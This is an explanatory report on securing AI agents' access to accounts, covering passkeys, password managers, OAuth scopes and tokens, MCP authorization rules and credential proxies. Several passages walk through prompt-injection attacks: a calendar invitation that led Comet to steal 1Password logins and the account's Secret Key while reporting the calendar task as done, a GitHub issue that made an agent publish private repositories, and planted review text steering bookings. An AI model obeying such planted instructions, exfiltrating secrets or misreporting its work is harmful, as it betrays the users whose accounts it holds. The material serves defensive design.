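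Before signing with a passkey, the device asks the user for a gesture, such as a fingerprint, a PIN or a tap on a security key. An agent can't supply this, so it has to stop and wait for the user. A password manager enforces the gesture itself, so it could in principle sign without one, but the site would then lose its evidence that a person was present. 1Password does not support passkeys in its Claude integration. Copes describes a common workaround in which the user signs in with the passkey and the agent continues in the resulting session. This works until the session expires, and it gives the agent the same access as any other signed-in session.

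### What hiding the password leaves exposed

The dots in a password field only hide the password from people looking at the screen. An agent that reads the page's code can still find it, and clicking "show password" makes it visible in the next screenshot. The risk is greatest after a failed sign-in, because the form stays open with the password in it. For this reason, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes, and Copes turns off screenshots in Browser Use.

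After a successful sign-in, the agent's browser still has the session cookie. The nine-hour limit applies to 1Password's copy of the login, not to the hotel's session, which lasts as long as the hotel allows. 1Password says that once the agent is signed in, its behavior depends on the agent product's safeguards.

Many agents start with access to far more than one hotel account. The agents in Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browsers work inside the user's ordinary browser profile, as does Claude in Chrome. Each profile has its own cookies, extensions and settings. If the user is signed in to email and a bank in that profile, text planted in a hotel review could direct the agent to either account. Atlas has a mode that starts the agent signed out of everything, and another that requires the user to keep the tab visible on sensitive sites.

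Copes recommends giving the agent its own browser profile, signed in to nothing, and making the password manager the only way into an account. An agent that signs in to a hotel site from this profile can misuse the hotel account but has no open session at the user's bank. "Sign in with Google" weakens this separation because it also signs the profile in to the user's Google account, which may include their email. Signing out of each site when the task ends limits how long the agent keeps its access.

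### How a calendar invitation opened a password vault

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack, also known as PleaseFix, in which a hijacked Comet browser stole passwords from an unlocked 1Password vault. The security firm reported it in November 2025. The attack began with a calendar invitation that looked normal at the top but had instructions much further down, where a person was unlikely to scroll. The user only had to ask Comet to deal with the meeting.

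The hidden text imitated Comet's format for button labels and internal reminders. It told the agent that the real "Yes" button was broken and to use the attacker's instead. The rest was a story, partly in Hebrew, about an assistant carrying out a series of tasks, which made the theft look like part of handling the invitation.

Comet then opened 1Password's website. The 1Password extension, which by default could stay unlocked for up to eight hours, was unlocked and automatically signed the browser in to the user's vault. The agent searched for a login, opened it, revealed the password, and sent the username and password to the attacker's server by visiting a URL that contained them. This happened in the background, and Comet reported that it had finished the calendar task.

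In a second version, the agent took over the whole 1Password account. It used the extension to fill in the current account password, changed the password, and copied the Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires when someone signs in on a new device. The attacker could then use the new password and Secret Key to open the vault from another machine. Multi-factor authentication would have blocked that sign-in but would not have stopped the agent from stealing individual passwords.

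The address check worked throughout, and the extension filled in the account password only at the correct address, 1Password's own site. The attack succeeded because the vault was also a website that the agent could use with all of the user's authority. 1Password concluded that this was not a vulnerability in its product. In the company's January advisory, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) stress that nobody bypassed its encryption and that the extension has no command to export everything at once. Both points are true but offer little reassurance, because the agent can still hand over the whole account.

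The two companies released these fixes in January and February 2026:

| Fix | Company | What it does | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch for automatic sign-in | 1Password | Lets the user stop the extension from opening the vault's website unasked | No |
| Confirmation before filling in a login | 1Password | Asks the user in a pop-up that the agent can't see | No |
| Better injection detection | Perplexity | Catches more attacks of this kind | Yes |
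| Stricter confirmation | Perplexity | Makes the agent ask before more sensitive actions | Yes |
| List of blocked sites | Perplexity | Keeps the agent off any site on the list | No |

Perplexity's two default fixes still depend on the agent recognizing an attack or a sensitive action, but the blocked-site list does not. Zenity says blocking 1Password's site would have prevented the whole attack. Turning on both of 1Password's settings would also have prevented it. Zenity criticizes both companies for leaving the strongest protections to the user, and the criticism is fair, since people who have never heard of this attack have no reason to look for them.

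1Password went further in July 2026 with Agentic Mode. When a compatible agent takes control of a tab, the extension automatically hides its menus there and limits the agent to logins the user has approved for the task. Cohen and Culea write that this works even for people who haven't set up the Claude integration, and with some other agents. Users of incompatible agents still need the older settings. Agent developers can avoid the problem by blocking the password manager's website in the agent's browser from the start, because agents ordinarily have no reason to visit it.

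Putting every password in one broker also makes the company that makes it a target. 1Password (2026) disclosed on 25 November 2026 that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to copy source code, put malicious code on the company's servers and download customers' names and email addresses. The attacker also got into the system that builds 1Password's software. According to the company, the attacker did not reach the vaults, the keys that protect them, or its apps and browser extensions. Hanson (2026) notes in *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* that the company has not disclosed how many customers the breach affected.

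The vaults were safe because 1Password encrypts them with keys that only the customers hold. Encryption would not have protected the vaults from a malicious version of the browser extension, which handles passwords after decryption. Access to the build system is therefore the most worrying part of the breach, even though 1Password reports no tampering with the extension. This risk applies to everyone who uses a password manager, with or without an agent.

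### Sites that refuse agents

A site may refuse an agent even if the password is delivered safely. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping assistant and in March 2026 won an injunction barring the assistant from Amazon accounts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August.

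The main question in the case was who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Comet runs on the user's machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never connect to Amazon. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

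Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers.

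Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon told users in a pop-up that access by an unauthorized agent broke the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use passwords without seeing them. That describes a brokered design, but it does not resolve Amazon's complaint about storage, because a broker run by Meta would still store Amazon passwords.

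The August ruling helps agents that run on the user's own computer. Its coverage of agents in cloud browsers, where the AI company's machine connects to the shop, is less clear. The ruling also does not force any site to accept agents. Amazon, for example, can still block them and enforce its terms. Copes says most banks forbid automated access in their terms, and he advises against sending an agent through a bank's login page. To read a balance, he suggests the bank's own export or a service that connects through a proper programming interface.

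## Granting limited access with OAuth tokens

Many services offer a programming interface that software can call directly instead of filling in web pages. A user can give an agent access to such an interface without sharing a password or a signed-in session. The usual method is OAuth 2.0, the standard used when an app requests permission to read a user's calendar. The user signs in on the service's own page, and the service gives the agent's software an access token that permits certain actions.

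In OAuth, the client is the program that requests access, here the agent's software. The authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens. The resource server, which in the hotel example is the hotel's booking interface, accepts those tokens. The hotel would usually run both servers.

### How the agent's software gets a token

The standard sequence is the authorization-code flow with PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). For the hotel booking, it goes like this:

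1. The client makes up a long random string, the code verifier, and calculates a hash of it, the code challenge.
2. The client opens the hotel's authorization page in the user's browser. The page's address contains the client's identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address and the code challenge.
3. The user signs in to the hotel on that page and approves the permissions.
4. The hotel sends the browser to the client's return address with a short-lived authorization code.
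5. The client sends the code and the code verifier directly to the authorization server.
6. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 2. If they match, it returns an access token, and sometimes a refresh token that the client can later trade for new access tokens.
7. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the booking interface.

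The hash in steps 1 and 6 is:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

PKCE protects against theft of the code in step 4. The code travels through the browser, where a malicious extension or another app on the device may be able to read it. To use the code, the thief would also need the verifier, which the client sends only to the authorization server. The thief has no practical way to work out the verifier from the challenge.

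| Value | User's browser | Agent's software | Authorization server | Booking interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Code challenge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorization code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code verifier | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for the password is correct only if the user signs in somewhere the agent can't watch. If the authorization page opens in a tab the agent controls, the agent may be able to read the password as the user types it. If the user is already signed in to the hotel in that browser, the agent could click "Allow" itself. The client should therefore open the page in a browser the agent can't operate.

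### Whether the model can read the token

OAuth hides the password from the client but still gives the client a working token. It treats the model and the software around it as a single client. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft standard for company sign-ins, gives an example in which "the AI agent" receives a token valid for 24 hours. The example doesn't distinguish between the model and its software, so a designer who follows it still has to decide whether the token may enter the model's context.

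The model doesn't need to see the OAuth token. It can write a request such as "book room 12 for two nights", and ordinary code can then add the token and remove it from anything that code logs or returns. If the token sits in a file or environment variable that the agent can read, text planted by an attacker can cause the model to send it elsewhere. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that OAuth issues bearer tokens by default and doesn't specify where clients keep their keys. A stricter design keeps tokens in a separate service, outside the agent's process.

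### Limiting what a token can do

A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A broad scope can let an attacker trick an agent into leaking private data. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack on an agent that used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Someone posted a malicious issue, normally a bug report or request, in a public repository. The agent read it, then read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. It could do this because one token covered every repository the user could access.

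This was misuse of a valid token rather than theft, so neither PKCE nor a shorter token lifetime would have stopped it. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped it, because GitHub would have denied access to the private ones.

A narrow scope is harder to set when a task involves both private and public repositories. If the user wants the agent to consult private code and then answer a question in public, the token has to allow both. A scope can't express the rule that what the agent reads in a private repository must stay out of public ones. A designer could split the work between two sessions with separate tokens, but something would still have to pass the answer from the private session to the public one.

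Audience restriction keeps a token from working at the wrong service. Suppose one travel company's authorization server issues tokens for both the hotel and a restaurant-booking service. If the hotel accepts any token from that server, a dishonest restaurant service could use the token the agent sends it to book rooms. To prevent this, the client names the interface it wants to use when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token's audience field, and the hotel rejects any token that doesn't name the hotel's own interface.

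A short token lifetime limits the damage from a leak that someone finds later. A ten-minute token left in a log is useless by the next day. A short lifetime does little against an attacker who uses the token immediately, and nothing against one who steers the agent while the token is valid. A leaked refresh token can also undo the benefit, because a thief may be able to exchange it for new access tokens.

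### Identifying who is using the token

If the agent uses the user's own token, the hotel can't tell whether the user or the agent canceled next month's trip. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, calls this impersonation. According to the review, applying OAuth unchanged to agents leads either to impersonation or to static keys with overly broad permissions.

Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, can distinguish the agent from the user. The client sends the authorization server one token that identifies the user (the subject) and another that identifies the agent (the actor). The server returns a new token that names both. The hotel can then let the agent book rooms but not change the email address on the account, even though the user can do both. The authorization server also has to check that this user delegated to this agent. Otherwise, Parecki and colleagues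 warn, a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and claim more authority than the agent has.

Longer chains of delegation remain a problem. If the booking agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the hotel needs evidence of both handovers, and *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that provides it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a format in which no agent can pass on more permission than it has.

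DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) turns a bearer token into a sender-constrained one, so someone who steals the token, for example from a log, can't use it without the client's private key. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key with a signed proof, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token. For each later request, the client signs a new proof containing the request's method and address. The booking interface checks the signature and compares the hash of the proof's public key with the hash in the token.

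DPoP's protection depends on where the private key is stored. If the key is in the same folder as the token, malware can take both. DPoP also doesn't help when planted text steers the agent, because the client signs those requests like any others. Parecki and colleagues note that in their scheme a server might silently ignore the proof, so the client should check the response for the hash to confirm that it received a protected token.

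### Putting the €300 limit in the token

A scope is usually a short label such as "bookings:write", which can't specify a price. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured list called authorization_details for permissions such as transferring 45 euros to one merchant. Each entry has a type and the fields that type needs. The authorization server asks the user to approve these details and enforces them together with the resource server.

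The table shows what a token for the hotel booking might contain, adapted from their example of a payment token. The values are made up, and a real hotel would define its own fields inside authorization_details.

| Field | Example value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.hotel.example | The hotel's authorization server issued the token |
| sub | guest-48213 | The user's account |
| act | travel-agent.example | The agent acting for the user |
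| aud | api.hotel.example | Only the booking interface may accept the token |
| iat, exp | 14:00, 14:10 | The token is valid for ten minutes |
| jti | 9e43f81b | A unique number for this token |
| cnf | Hash of a public key | Each request needs a signature from the matching private key |
| authorization_details: type | room_booking | Which of the hotel's rules apply to the fields below |
| actions | book | The agent can't cancel bookings or edit the account |
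| city, dates | Lisbon, 12–14 March 2027 | The agent can't book anywhere else or for other nights |
| refundable | true | The agent can't book a non-refundable room |
| maximum | 300.00 EUR | The highest total price for one booking |

With this token, the hotel would accept the €240 room in Lisbon. It would refuse the €290 non-refundable room in the wrong city, which a €300 limit alone would allow. The hotel still needs the passport number and a way to collect the money, such as a card already saved in the user's account.

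The maximum doesn't limit total spending by itself. An agent could make five €300 bookings in ten minutes, each within the limit. To prevent this, the hotel has to record the token's unique number and refuse a second booking with the same token, or keep a running total of the spending on it.

An entry also grants every combination of the actions and data types it lists. Lodderstedt and colleagues show that an entry listing "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" allows all four combinations, so a client that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries. There is also no general way to compare two sets of details. If the agent later asks for a token with a €250 limit, the hotel needs its own code to check that €250 is within the €300 the user approved.

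The request passes through the browser, where someone could change €300 to €3,000 before the authorization server sees it. The client can prevent this by signing the request or by sending it directly to the server in advance. The approval page should also show the amount, so that the user can catch a mistake the agent made in the original request.

Every hotel chain could define these fields differently, which is a further obstacle for a general-purpose agent. The standard has no way to describe the fields, so the developer and the service have to agree on them beforehand, according to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026). Zehavi proposes a machine-readable description that a client could fetch. Until services publish such descriptions, an agent dealing with a new hotel will probably have to use ordinary scopes.

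### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Agents most often encounter OAuth through MCP, a protocol that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as "search rooms" and "book room", and the agent's software acts as the client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building with MCP.

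The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (28 July 2026), add a discovery stage to the flow described earlier so that an agent can connect to a server it has never encountered. The client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the request and points to a document that names its authorization server. The client fetches the authorization server's description to find where to send the user, then runs the authorization-code flow with PKCE. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, nobody has to edit a configuration file or paste in a client secret.

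The authorization server also has to identify clients it has never dealt with. Preferably, the client uses a web address as its identifier and publishes its name and permitted return addresses there. The authorization server fetches that page and checks that the return address in the request is on the list. An attacker who copies the client's identifier therefore can't have the authorization code sent to an unlisted address.

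The token rules require the client to name the MCP server in both of its requests to the authorization server, and require the MCP server to reject any token issued for another audience. The server also must not pass the client's token on to other services, so a hotel's MCP server that needs a payment company's interface has to get a separate token for it. The client must never put a token in a web address, where it could end up in logs.

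Another rule protects agents that connect to many servers. A malicious MCP server might trick the client into sending it a code that a legitimate authorization server issued. Before opening the browser, the client must record which authorization server it expects a response from. If the response names a different one, the client must discard the response. Some authorization servers don't yet include their name, and the client may then skip the check, but a future version of the rules will probably require the name. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog adds that a client must not reuse its own credentials with a different authorization server.

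If a token doesn't cover an action, the server replies with the scopes the action requires, and the client asks the user for a new token. This lets an agent start with few permissions. However, the client should request the new scopes together with all the earlier ones, so the agent's permissions can only grow during a session. An agent that looked up one booking in the morning and canceled another at noon can still look up and cancel bookings in the afternoon, when it might read a review containing malicious instructions. A designer can limit this buildup by discarding the token after each task.

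The rules also leave gaps. Authorization is optional, so an MCP server can follow the protocol without using OAuth. Servers that run as local programs are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead, where a coding agent can often read them. The standard request format uses a bearer token, so a developer who wants DPoP has to add it.

### When an employer approves the access

A company with thousands of employees and dozens of MCP servers would need a great many approval screens. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead people to approve requests blindly. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a draft standard by Parecki and colleagues, moves the approval decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to all their work applications.

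An employee signs in to the agent through the identity provider, which gives the agent's software a signed statement of who the employee is. When the agent needs a tool, the software sends that statement to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the tool's authorization server. If company policy allows it, the identity provider signs the grant. The software then exchanges the grant for an access token at the tool's authorization server, which can still narrow the permissions or refuse.

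Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* describes how Claude uses this flow to connect employees to tools without showing them a consent screen. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, supports the flow in a private beta and still issues its own tokens with limited scopes.

The grant is hard to misuse because it works at only one authorization server and, in the draft's agent example, expires within minutes. The access token that follows is weaker because, in the same example, it is an ordinary bearer token that lasts 24 hours. Ganesan also objects that the grant includes no evidence about the agent's keys or the machine it runs on.

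Without the consent screen, an agent that follows planted instructions can get a token for any approved tool without the employee noticing, so the administrator has to keep the list of approved tools and scopes short. The draft also recommends the flow only for clients that can keep their own secret, such as software on a company's servers. Other clients should keep asking the user for consent. In the hotel booking example, the hotel's authorization server must already trust the user's identity provider, so the scheme would suit an employee using a company travel service better than someone planning a holiday.

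### Proving that an agent acts for a user

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has permitted the action. The first token identifies the user, as in existing sign-in systems. The second identifies the agent and describes its properties. The third, the delegation token, links the other two and lists what the agent may do.

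They argue that current limits on agents are one-sided. A user can tell an agent to stay within a budget, but the hotel taking the booking never learns about the instruction and so can't enforce it. In their example, a doctor's agent signs in to a telemedicine site with ordinary credentials. The site treats the agent as if it had all the doctor's abilities and shows it a video assessment, which it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the site had been told about the agent's limits, it could have asked for a human review.

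South and colleagues suggest that, for a flight purchase, the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. They also propose turning permissions written in everyday language into exact rules that software can check. This would be convenient, but a mistranslation could grant too much access. Zhou and Zhang likewise say that the safety of similar systems depends on whether the translation preserves what the user meant. Showing the finished rule to the user, with the amount and dates filled in, would catch some of the mistakes.

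The proposal would let a site tell when an agent is acting for a customer. But the site can also use this identification to block agents, which gives agent developers a reason not to adopt the proposal. Valid tokens also don't show that the user wanted the specific action. If a hostile review leads the agent to book a different room within the limits, all three tokens are still valid.

### How many services use OAuth

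All of this depends on services supporting OAuth, but in the largest count of MCP servers, few servers used it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers 5,205 open-source servers analyzed by the security company Astrix. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix also found that 79% of the API keys reached the server through environment variables.

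The survey counted published programs regardless of how many people used them, so an abandoned hobby project counted as much as a popular server. It also predates the July 2026 rules. A newer count, which Ganesan cites, found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them still worked. This count doesn't measure how many servers use OAuth, but it shows that developers were still accidentally publishing files that contained working keys.

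*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that most shopping sites have no standard way for a customer to delegate purchases to an agent, and it presents a demonstration site that does. The customer sets what each agent may access, and a separate authorization service gives the agent a temporary key. To sign in, the agent uses HMAC to combine the key with a random number from the site, so it never needs the customer's password. A highly trusted agent can work for two hours before it has to sign in again, and the least trusted for five minutes. Each site's owner has to build this system, and a hotel, for example, may have little reason to do so if only a few of its customers use agents.

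Static keys also persist because, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains, many MCP servers connect an agent to another company's API, and some of those APIs don't support OAuth. The user then has to give the MCP server a long-lived API key, even if the server's developer follows the protocol carefully. Such a key often has no price limit or audience restriction, so the main protection left is to keep it where the agent can't read it.

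## Keeping API keys and tokens in a separate service

An API key usually sits in a file or an environment variable on the machine where the agent runs, so any program with the user's permissions can copy it. A developer can avoid this by moving the key to a separate service that adds it to the agent's outgoing requests.

### Keys stored next to the agent

Chen and colleagues' audit of downloadable agent skills shows how often keys stored this way leak. Of the 17,022 skills they sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials, through 1,708 separate faults. The sample was a tenth of the marketplace, so the whole marketplace probably contained about 5,200 leaking skills. In 466 of the 520, the leak occurred while the skill was running and required no special privileges.

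Deleting a key from a published skill doesn't make the key safe again. Developers had written credentials into the published files of 107 skills. Most removed them after the researchers reported the problem, but credentials from these skills remained in more than 50 forks (copies made by other developers). To make a copied key useless, someone has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

Attackers also steal keys in bulk, and Ganesan lists two such thefts from developers' machines. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. The malware also used AI coding tools it found on the machines to search for secrets. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in 2025 and 2026, stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, then used them to publish infected versions of packages the victims maintained. Better resistance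 to prompt injection would not have stopped either theft, because malware can read a key file without a model's help.

### One request, before and after

In the proxy form of a broker, the agent's network traffic passes through a program outside the agent's environment, and that program holds the key. Suppose the hotel's booking interface accepts only an API key. A booking then goes like this:

1. The developer gives the key to the proxy and lists api.hotel.example as the only host that may receive it.
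2. The agent's environment contains a placeholder, here "HOTEL_KEY". The agent writes its request as if the placeholder were the key.
3. The proxy checks the request's destination and any other rules, such as which actions the agent may take.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the hotel.
5. The proxy returns the hotel's reply to the agent.

| Part of the request | As the agent sends it | As the hotel receives it |
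|---|---|---|
| Host | api.hotel.example | api.hotel.example |
| Action | POST /bookings | POST /bookings |
| Authorization header | Bearer HOTEL_KEY | Bearer 7fq2-91xd-c04m |
| Body | Room 12, 12–14 March 2027, €240 | Room 12, 12–14 March 2027, €240 |

If planted text makes the agent send this request to an attacker's server, the attacker gets at most the placeholder "HOTEL_KEY". Malware that copies the agent's environment variables gets the same useless text. Some proxies don't need a placeholder. In an example from ZenML, the agent sends a request to a company wiki without any credential, and the proxy adds the whole authorization header.

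Encryption complicates step 4. HTTPS normally encrypts the connection between the agent's program and the hotel, so a proxy in between can't read or change the request. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes two solutions. In the first, the proxy decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again, which works only if the agent's machine trusts the proxy's certificate. In the second, the developer gives the agent a tool, such as "book room", that runs outside the agent's environment and makes the authenticated call itself. The tool avoids the decryption, but someone has to write one for every service. A decrypting proxy works with any web service, but it can read everything the agent sends through it, including the passport number.

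The agent must also have no route to the network except through the proxy. Some programs ignore proxy settings, and Node.js's standard function for web requests does so by default. A request that skips the proxy carries only the placeholder, so the key is safe, but the proxy can't apply its rules to the request or log it. Anthropic's guide suggests removing all of the agent's network access except a connection to the proxy.

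### How the large platforms do it

Several agent platforms now have this built in. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a tool that lets models run commands in a container, using a list that pairs each secret with the domain that may receive it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces a similar feature in public beta. Docker's *Credentials* describes sandboxes that run on a developer's own machine. OpenClaw and NVIDIA have their own versions.

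| Platform | What the agent's environment holds | How the real key gets in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted shell | A placeholder name | A separate process adds it for approved domains |
| Claude Managed Agents | A placeholder in an environment variable | Anthropic adds it at the network boundary for allowed domains |
| Docker Sandboxes | The text "proxy-managed" | A proxy on the host machine writes it into the header |
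| OpenClaw | An environment variable | A proxy, off by default, adds it for hosts listed with that secret |
| NVIDIA OpenShell (model calls) | No usable key | A router removes any credential the agent sent and adds the real one |

How well the service protects secrets depends on its settings. Anthropic's developer reference describes a "limited" setting, which inserts a secret only for listed hosts, and an "unrestricted" one, which inserts it for any host the agent may contact. Under the unrestricted setting, a planted instruction could send the hotel's key to any other permitted site. OpenClaw never inserts a secret that has no listed hosts. When it refuses a request, it prints the command that would allow the new host. This is convenient, but an agent that can run the command could add an attacker's host, so only the user should be able to change the list.

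A product that "injects" credentials may put them inside the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a stored secret copied there is still exposed to any code the agent writes. NVIDIA promises that the agent never has the real key, but that promise covers model calls, and NVIDIA's gateway also injects credentials into the sandbox during setup. Developers therefore have to check where each key ends up.

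When a key has to be inside the sandbox, it should permit very little. OpenAI gives the example of the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service. The agent's code can read this key but can use it only to connect environments. In Docker's version, the real keys can be kept outside Docker's own store. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the host machine can fetch them from 1Password or Amazon's secret store and still give the sandbox only the placeholder.

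### What an attacker can still do

A proxy that checks only the destination will forward a harmful request if the destination is allowed. For example, planted text could make the agent cancel next month's trip, and the proxy would forward the cancellation because it also goes to api.hotel.example with a valid placeholder. The proxy can prevent this if its rules also cover the action and the price, but the developer has to write those rules for each service's request format.

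A list of allowed hosts is especially weak for cloud storage. Anthropic points out that one Amazon or Google storage address serves every customer of that cloud, so the list limits which services Claude can call but not whose accounts it can reach. An attacker could rent storage at the same address and have the agent copy the user's files into it.

A service can also return the key to the agent in its reply. In OpenAI's example of its placeholder feature, the model calls a public test site with a dummy key and reports what it sees. The site replies with the headers it received, so the reply contains the dummy key unless something removes it. OpenAI says that real values do not appear in context the model can see, but its guide doesn't explain what happens to such a reply. A proxy could search each reply for the key and blank it out, but it would miss a key that the service had encoded or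 split up. Keeping debugging sites like this one off the list of allowed hosts is safer.

The agent's own request can cause a similar leak. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a setting that lets the developer choose whether to replace placeholders in the request's headers, body or both. If body replacement is on, an agent that writes the placeholder in a public comment on an allowed site would publish the real key. The developer should turn off body replacement unless the service expects the key there.

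Some services also issue new keys to anyone who already has a valid one. The reply then contains a new secret that the proxy can't recognize. Anthropic's connection to Google Cloud blocks requests to create account keys or read existing ones, unless the administrator turns this protection off.

The proxy is also a target, because it holds everyone's keys. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a proxy that thousands of companies use to reach AI models. The attackers added code to published versions of the software that stole model keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from any machine that ran them. The wider campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. The risk extends to credential proxies, since Anthropic's deployment guide lists LiteLLM among the programs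 a developer could use as one.

### Splitting the broker in two

CB4A is Hartman's proposal for limiting the damage from such a theft. It is an individual draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it passed its stated expiry date on 30 September 2026. It splits the broker into a part that approves requests and never touches keys, and a part that handles keys and acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who takes over the approving part gets no keys directly, but one who also controls an agent could approve that agent's requests and receive valid tokens.

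Hartman describes three ways to provide access:

- **Proxy:** the broker inserts the key and makes the call, as in the hotel example.
- **Short-lived token:** the broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes, and the agent calls the service with it.
- **Temporary loan:** the broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it after the task.

The draft recommends short-lived tokens wherever the service can issue them, because a proxy slows every call and stops all of them if it fails. The drawback is that the agent briefly holds a real token, which Hartman would protect with DPoP. Temporarily lending the agent a key is a last resort for old services, because if revocation fails, the agent keeps a working key indefinitely.

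Each request also includes the agent's reason for making it, which the draft forbids the component that approves requests from considering. However, riskier requests also go to a person for approval, and that person sees the agent's reason, so a hijacked agent could still benefit from writing a persuasive one. Hartman's conclusion that the agent gains nothing by doing so is therefore too optimistic.

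Other parts of the draft are useful in any broker. The broker stores a few decoy keys that no real task needs, and any attempt to use one raises an alarm. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials. Even so, Hartman rates an attacker taking over the component that handles keys as the most serious threat, and accepts that such an attacker could read a key while the broker uses it.

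### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

An ordinary proxy carries out any request that its rules allow, whether or not the user wanted it. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), by Yu and colleagues, adds the user's signature. It aims to let an agent cause an operation without gaining reusable authority. Yu and colleagues define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service by holding either the secret or anything derived from it that the service accepts. A ten-minute access token gives reusable authority because its holder can make many calls in that time, so the short-lived tokens that Hartman recommends do not meet SUDP's goal.

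SUDP has three roles. The requester is the agent, including every component that the model's output can influence. The authorizer is normally the user, who approves operations with a passkey. The custodian is the broker, which stores the secrets in encrypted form and makes the API calls. The hotel needs no changes, because it still receives its usual API key.

Yu and colleagues list seven properties that a system should have:

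| Property | In plain words | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to the user's approval | Control the agent and the network |
| Operation binding | Nobody can use an approval for a different operation | Control the agent and the network |
| Use boundedness | The agent can't exceed the approved period or number of uses | Control the agent and the network |
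| Confidentiality under requester compromise | Taking over the agent doesn't reveal the secret | Control the agent and the network |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | Copying the custodian's stored data doesn't reveal the secret | Copy the stored data |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory while it works doesn't reveal the secret | Read the memory |
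| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is no help in another | Steal the secret from one period |

A system solves the basic problem if it has the four properties that hold against an attacker who controls the agent and the network. The remaining properties protect against attacks on the custodian.

### A grant for one operation

The user's approval takes the form of a signed grant. For the €240 hotel room, the protocol works like this:

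1. The agent proposes the booking to the custodian, using a reference in place of the API key.
2. The custodian writes the booking in a fixed format, adds a new random number and sends both to the user's device.
3. The device shows the booking. If the user approves, the passkey signs a value calculated from the booking and the random number.
4. The device sends the signed grant to the custodian over an encrypted channel, along with a key that unlocks the custodian's store.
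5. The custodian marks the random number as used, recalculates the value from the booking it received, and checks the signature.
6. The custodian unlocks the API key, makes the booking and returns only the result to the agent.

The passkey signs this value:

b = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the full description of the operation, r is the random number, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The label is fixed text that prevents anyone from using the signature in another part of the protocol. If the agent changes €240 to €2,400 after the approval, H(o) changes, the custodian calculates a different b, and the signature no longer matches. If the agent sends the same grant twice, the custodian rejects the second because r has already been used.

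Yu and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that an attacker gets an unapproved operation accepted or has one random number accepted twice:

P ≤ N·ε₁ + ε₂ + q² / 2^λ

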